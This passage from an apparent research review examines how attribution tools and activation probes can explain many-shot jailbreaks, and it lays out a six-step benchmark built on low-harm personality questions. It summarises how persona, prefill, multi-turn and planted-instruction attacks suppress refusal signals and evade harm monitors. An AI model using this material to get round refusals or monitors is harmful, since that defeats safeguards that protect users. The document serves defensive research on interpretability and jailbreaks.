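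Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality traits, including psychopathy and narcissism, with 0 to 128 demonstrations. They fitted it to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at others. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour became more likely than not, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

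Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, since the probability is close to 1 at every steering strength when there are many demonstrations. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show how much one demonstration adds for one query. The formula failed when steering was very strong, and the answers moved towards chance even after many demonstrations. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

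Still, the experiment shows that these directions can change behaviour and that their effect roughly adds to that of demonstrations. It doesn't show that demonstrations work by moving the activations along the same direction, because two influences acting through separate parts of the model could also add up. To find out, a tester could add demonstrations while keeping the activation's component along the direction fixed at the value it has without them. If harmful replies stopped becoming more likely, the demonstrations' effect would depend on that direction, whereas if they increased as before, the probe would be tracking a side effect.

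In an exploratory analysis, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed a steering direction with a demonstration in the prompt, and it suddenly became less similar to the direction from isolated questions. Directions computed with demonstrations also steered the model less when scaled to the same length. Axes fitted to isolated prompts, like those in the drift experiment, may therefore miss part of what changes in a long prompt.

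*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pruned models by removing weights they link to harmful replies, then tested them with up to 256 harmful demonstrations. The harmfulness of the replies stayed nearly flat in two pruned Qwen models but rose with the shot count in the unpruned ones. This is better causal evidence than a probe reading because removing the weights nearly eliminated the growth. However, the result depends on the scoring method. Judges that looked for any harmful content could not reliably tell pruned models from unpruned ones, perhaps because a damaged model may repeat harmful text from the prompt. Pruning could also flatten the curve by weakening in-context learning in general, which a tester could check with harmless demonstrations.

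### Whether the model still registers harm

A model might comply because the demonstrations have stopped it from recognising the request as harmful, or it might recognise the harm and comply anyway. Studies of other jailbreaks have found both. Chua and colleagues measured activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions under three attacks, none of which used many-shot prompts. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. Rewriting the request did the opposite, and disguising it as code suppressed both readings. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, the harmfulness reading recovered strongly under the first two attacks and weakly when the request was disguised as code.

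*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) includes many-shot prompts, but pools them with other attacks and reports no separate result for them in its main analysis. Yin, Han and Li kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken version. In those cases, refusal-related activation in the middle layers fell to 56 per cent of its level for the plain requests in Llama-2-7B and to 72 per cent in Llama-3-8B. The measure ignores whether the activation is positive or negative, so it also counts activity that works against refusal.

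The signal's position in the prompt also matters. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a run on a harmful request into a run on a matching harmless one, and recorded where this made the model refuse. Over 40 pairs of requests, the effect was strongest just after the harmful word and weaker at the final token. Text added after the request can't change those earlier activations, but the demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak come before the query and can affect every token of it. A detector that works well against text added after the request may therefore do worse against many-shot jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues did not test their detector on many-shot prompts.

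Even if a harm signal survives, it may have little influence on the reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack that supplies the beginning of the assistant's answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a monitor based on the harm direction caught every harmful prompt under attack with no false alarms. But adding that direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. At the best settings, it refused 71 to 83 per cent of harmful requests and 40 to 50 per cent of harmless ones. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting and correcting false statements. Steering did not correct the output in any of the seven models tested.

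In a many-shot prompt, a high harm reading is also ambiguous, because the demonstrations are harmful whatever the final request is. To address this, a tester can read both directions at the target query, then repeat the measurement with a harmless query after the same demonstrations. If the harmfulness readings for the two queries move closer together as demonstrations are added, the model is losing the distinction between them. If both readings fall by the same amount, the model still distinguishes the queries, and the drift is a general effect of the preceding text. The drift experiment used only a harmful query, so it can't tell these two cases apart.

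## How the tools compare and what a complete test needs

No published study seems to have run an attribution method or a probe on many-shot jailbreak prompts and checked both how its output grows with the number of shots and which demonstrations it picks out. Anil and colleagues measured how the attack's effect grows with the number of shots but tested no attribution method. Dai and Patel built prompts with known mixtures and recommend such prompts for diagnosing models, but they leave interpretability methods to future work. The drift experiment in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* comes closest because it read activations on real many-shot prompts, but it stopped at 16 demonstrations and did not score them individually.

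The best evidence on how individual examples combine comes from harmless tasks. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied function vectors, which are the combined output of a few attention heads at the last token of a prompt. Adding a function vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task the examples demonstrated. To get a vector for each example, the researchers blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on that example and the query. In Gemma-2-2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt and had most of the same effect when added to prompts without examples.

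The weights in that sum depended only on an example's position. On ordinary tasks, the heads' attention also mostly followed position, with later examples getting more. Content made a clear difference when some examples fitted several tasks and others fitted only one. A tool for many-shot prompts therefore has to do better than a rule based only on position. The main experiments used 3 to 10 examples, with a small check at 20, so it is unclear whether the sum would still work with 128 examples.

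### What each kind of tool has shown

In the table, "many-shot" marks a result on many-shot jailbreak prompts, and "planted" marks a result on other prompts with a known cause. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from how the tool works.

| Tool | Does its output follow the growth curve? | Does it find the demonstrations that matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Inferred: no, its total shrinks as demonstrations become redundant | Planted: poor with several copies of the cause |
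| Shapley values | Inferred: yes, but by definition | Planted: good with enough runs |
| ContextCite | Inferred: no, its total is too small | Planted: good for one cause, weaker for several |
| TracLLM | Inferred: no, it scores only a few texts | Planted: good. Inferred: near chance if demonstrations are alike |
| AttnTrace, AT2 | Inferred: not reliably, attention shares have a curve of their own | Planted: good for a few texts |
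| DETAIL | Inferred: no | Planted: finds wrong labels among 20 harmless examples |
| Probes | Many-shot: readings in the right order from 1 to 16, rate of growth not compared | Inferred: possible, with a reading after each demonstration |
| Gradients | No evidence | Planted: very poor |
| Asking the model | No evidence | Planted: varies widely, can be misled |

The last two rows come from the tests of TracLLM by Wang and colleagues. They planted five copies of an instruction in MuSiQue documents. Gradient methods, which measure the reply's sensitivity to each token, found 4 per cent of the planted passages. Llama-3.1-8B found 17 per cent when asked to cite the passages behind its reply, and GPT-4o found 60 per cent. GPT-4o's figure fell to 36 per cent when the planted text also included an instruction not to cite it. When the planted texts were false documents instead of instructions, GPT-4o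 did about as well as TracLLM or better on three datasets. Asking a strong model takes little computation and therefore belongs in any comparison, but the model's answer needs checking.

Only the row for probes contains a result from many-shot prompts. The planted results come from prompts with a few influential texts, not hundreds that each have little influence.

### Checking the tool on an artificial case

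Before using a language model, a tester can run a tool on a small program whose causes are known exactly. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) argues that every attribution method should be checked this way, and does so for two methods of finding which step made an AI agent fail. In one program, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, while a third step was irrelevant. The total effect was 0.91, so the correct score for each of the two steps was 0.455. Their estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, and the third step's was about zero. Scores from changing one step at a time added up to more than the total effect.

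Leave-one-out has the opposite fault when demonstrations are redundant, because its scores then add up to far too little. An artificial check should therefore include both causes that work only together and causes that can replace one another. For many-shot prompts, the tester could add a program that follows the bounded power law, with 16 active demonstrations among 128.

### A complete test in six steps

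1. Choose a behaviour that does little harm and follows the same kind of curve. Yes-or-no personality questions are the most convenient. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* used sets of 1,000 questions and reproduced the steep rise on Llama-3.1-8B with at most 128 demonstrations. Half of the questions in each set call for "Yes" and half for "No", so a model can't match the trait by repeating one word. Two of the sets, on moral nihilism and on the belief that life has no meaning, are not necessarily harmful at all. Insults would also work, but Ackerman and Panickssery found a very shallow slope for them on the same model, which makes it harder to detect errors in a tool's slope.

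2. Measure the curve. For each target question, record the log-odds of the answer that fits the trait with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 demonstrations, using several random draws at each count. Drop questions that the model already answers this way without demonstrations.

3. Build mixed prompts. Each could contain 16 harmful dialogues, in which the assistant gives the answer that fits the trait, and 112 harmless ones in a new random order. The harmless ones could come from sets about an interest in science or music, answered as the model would answer anyway. Then check that replacing the 16 with harmless dialogues lowers the log-odds. A comparison with an empty prompt would not be enough, because harmless dialogues can outweigh harmful ones, as they did in Dai and Patel's Llama.

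4. Run every tool on the same prompts and replies. Fix its settings beforehand on other prompts, and withhold the labels that say which dialogues are harmful. Also run some trivial rules, including random choice, a count of the dialogues, a ranking by position and a detector of harmful content.

5. Replace the dialogues that each tool ranks highest with harmless ones of the same length, and measure the log-odds again. Compare the fall with the one from replacing the same number chosen at random, and with the level when no harmful dialogues are present.

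6. Keep the demonstrations and change the target question to one that they do not affect. A correct tool's scores should fall to about zero. If a version of the model trained to resist the demonstrations is available, run the tools on that too. Ackerman and Panickssery's trained model may not serve here, because they measured its resistance on insults and harmful requests, not personality questions.

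The comparison in step 5 with a prompt free of harmful dialogues matters because the behaviour can have other causes. Wang and colleagues planted three false documents for each question, then removed the texts that TracLLM identified. On HotpotQA, the rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer fell from 68 to 19 per cent. The rate without any attack was 17 per cent, so only about 4 per cent of the attack's effect remained. On MS MARCO, the rate fell from 39 to 16 per cent, but it was 9 per cent without an attack, so nearly a quarter of the effect remained.

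A test also needs an estimate of noise. Shah's method includes a null change, in which the agent makes the same decision again. In a many-shot prompt, the tester can swap one harmful dialogue for another drawn at random and record how much the log-odds move. If removing a dialogue moves the log-odds no more than this swap does, the result does not confirm the tool's high ranking of that dialogue.

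### Scoring the demonstrations a tool names

The simplest score is the share of harmful dialogues among the 16 that the tool ranks highest. If 12 of them are harmful, the tool scores 0.75. Picking 16 of the 128 dialogues at random would find two harmful ones on average, a score of 0.125. It would find five or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so finding 12 is very unlikely to be chance. Because the prompt contains 16 harmful dialogues and the tool selects 16, its precision and recall are both 0.75.

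This score is meaningful only if the dialogues are in random order. If all 16 harmful dialogues came last, as in Dai and Patel's main experiments, a rule that picked the 16 dialogues nearest the query would score 1.0 regardless of their content. In random order, the same rule averages 0.125. The tester should average the score over many random orders, because in any single order the harmful dialogues may fall near the end by chance.

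### Why labels are not enough

A high score on this measure shows that the tool's choices match the labels, but not that the dialogues it selected changed the answer. A content detector would score 1.0 even if the demonstrations had no effect on the model's answer. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe the same weakness in methods that trace a reply to training data by similarity. These methods find related examples but do not show that any of them caused the reply.

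Harmful text can also be present without causing the outcome. In one case from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of annotated agent runs, a tool's output contained a planted instruction, but the agent carried on with the user's original request. The annotation lists the user's request as the cause and the planted instruction as a distractor. Similarly, Anil and colleagues' harmful demonstrations about discrimination failed to jailbreak the model on deception queries.

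An invented case shows how the two standards can give different results. Suppose a prompt has 8 harmful dialogues in each half, in otherwise random order. Only those in the second half affect the answer, and each adds 0.3 to the answer's log-odds. The table gives the average results for different rules and compares them with those for a prompt in which all 16 harmful dialogues come last. The "fall" is how much the log-odds drop after the tester replaces the four highest-ranked dialogues.

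| Ranking rule | Harmful share of top 16, mixed order | Fall, mixed order | Harmful share of top 16, harmful last | Fall, harmful last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Nearest to the query | 0.125 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Harmful content | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| True effect | 0.53 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

With the dialogues in mixed order, a tool that measured every effect correctly would have a label score of only 0.53, because it would put the 8 influential dialogues at the top and then choose at random among 120 with no effect. The content detector would get a perfect label score, but replacing its top four dialogues would lower the log-odds by only half as much as replacing the correct tool's top four. With the harmful dialogues last, all the rules except random choice would look equally good.

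The tester replaces only four dialogues in this case. Replacing all 16 that the content detector flags would remove every harmful dialogue, including the ones that matter, so the detector would look as good as the correct tool. The number replaced therefore has to be well below the number of harmful dialogues.

The tester can also compare the harmful dialogues with one another, by measuring the effect of replacing each one and calculating the rank correlation between these effects and the tool's scores. A detector that gives all harmful dialogues the same score can't predict which of them have larger effects. The individual effects may be tiny when dialogues are redundant, so the tester should average them over many prompts or replace dialogues in small groups.

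Even these measures would not expose a rule that ranked harmful dialogues first and then sorted them by position. In the invented case, the rule would score 1.00 and 1.20 in mixed order. Changing the target question to one that the dialogues do not affect would expose the rule, because its ranking and scores would stay the same.

### Scoring the growth curve

The tools' outputs are in different units, so the tester needs a comparison that does not depend on scale. One option is to compare slopes on log-log axes. The tester plots the gain in log-odds over a prompt with no demonstrations against the shot count, then does the same with the change in a probe's reading or the total of a tool's scores. Multiplying a tool's output by ten moves its line up but does not change the slope. In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personality questions, the gain from demonstrations is γn^(1−α),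 which gives a straight line with slope 1 − α.

Suppose that the behavioural slope is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.04, and that the tester decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 0.15. These are invented results for three tools:

| Tool | Slope | Standard error | Difference from behaviour, 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts dialogues | 1.00 | 0 | 0.42 to 0.58 | Fail |
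| Probe A | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 | Pass |
| Probe B | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.45 to 0.35 | Inconclusive |

Probe B's slope differs from the behavioural one by only 0.05, but its error is so large that the true difference could be far outside the limit. A tester who checked only for a statistically significant difference would pass it, and would be more likely to pass noisier tools. Requiring the whole interval to lie within the limit avoids this.

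The intervals in the table treat the two slopes as independent, but both slopes come from the same target questions, which are also reused across shot counts. To account for this, the tester can draw whole questions at random with replacement, refit both slopes, and repeat this many times. The spread of the differences between the slopes gives the interval. The tester should also look at the plots, because curves with different shapes can have the same fitted slope.

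A tool has to pass both tests separately, because averaging the scores would hide a failure. Shapley values match the slope by definition, so only the test on individual demonstrations provides evidence about them.

### Whether a pass carries over to other failures

A tool that passes the many-shot test may still fail when the cause is a single hidden instruction. With 16 harmful dialogues, it can miss four and still score 0.75, but missing the only cause leaves the model's behavior unexplained. Scoring dialogues in groups helps when each has a small effect, but it makes one influential sentence harder to locate.

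A tool that fails the many-shot test may still succeed on a single instruction. TracLLM found an average of 93 per cent of the planted passages across three datasets when there was one planted instruction, and 79 per cent when there were five, but its search would probably do little better than chance on interchangeable demonstrations. A tester should therefore report results for single instructions and many-shot prompts separately.

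Benchmarks built from agent failures cover some of what the many-shot test leaves out. Every case in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) has exactly one annotated source, which makes scoring unambiguous but excludes shared causes. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 long failures in which people marked the earliest decisive step. The paper's own method identified that exact step in 24.1 per cent of cases, and the strongest alternative did so in 13.2 per cent. These labels are more realistic than a planted cause but less certain, because they are human judgements. According to the paper, its checks on the evidence a method cites do not establish causal correctness either.

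Slow drift in a real conversation is harder still, because there may be no turn that anyone would label harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that by the end of gradually escalating conversations, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those of benign text than to those of harmful text. A probe for harmful content could therefore classify the reply as benign just as the model failed. Lee and colleagues also describe poor generalisation across tasks and datasets as a known problem with probes, so success on personality questions is weak evidence that they will detect other kinds of harm.

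Real conversations also differ from many-shot prompts in that each turn responds to earlier ones, so changing an early turn would have changed everything after it. Shah's method handles this by rerunning the agent from the changed step. But the agent then also makes the decisive later choice again, so even an irrelevant early step seems to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. A many-shot prompt doesn't test whether a tool can handle this problem.

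The insult task could be used to add both situations at low risk. In one extra prompt, a single line in an otherwise polite conversation could ask for rude replies, and that line would be the one correct answer. In another, each of the assistant's replies could be slightly ruder than the last. That prompt would have no clear boundary between harmless and harmful turns, so the tester would have to judge the tool by changing the turns it identifies, rerunning the conversation from there, and seeing what happens.
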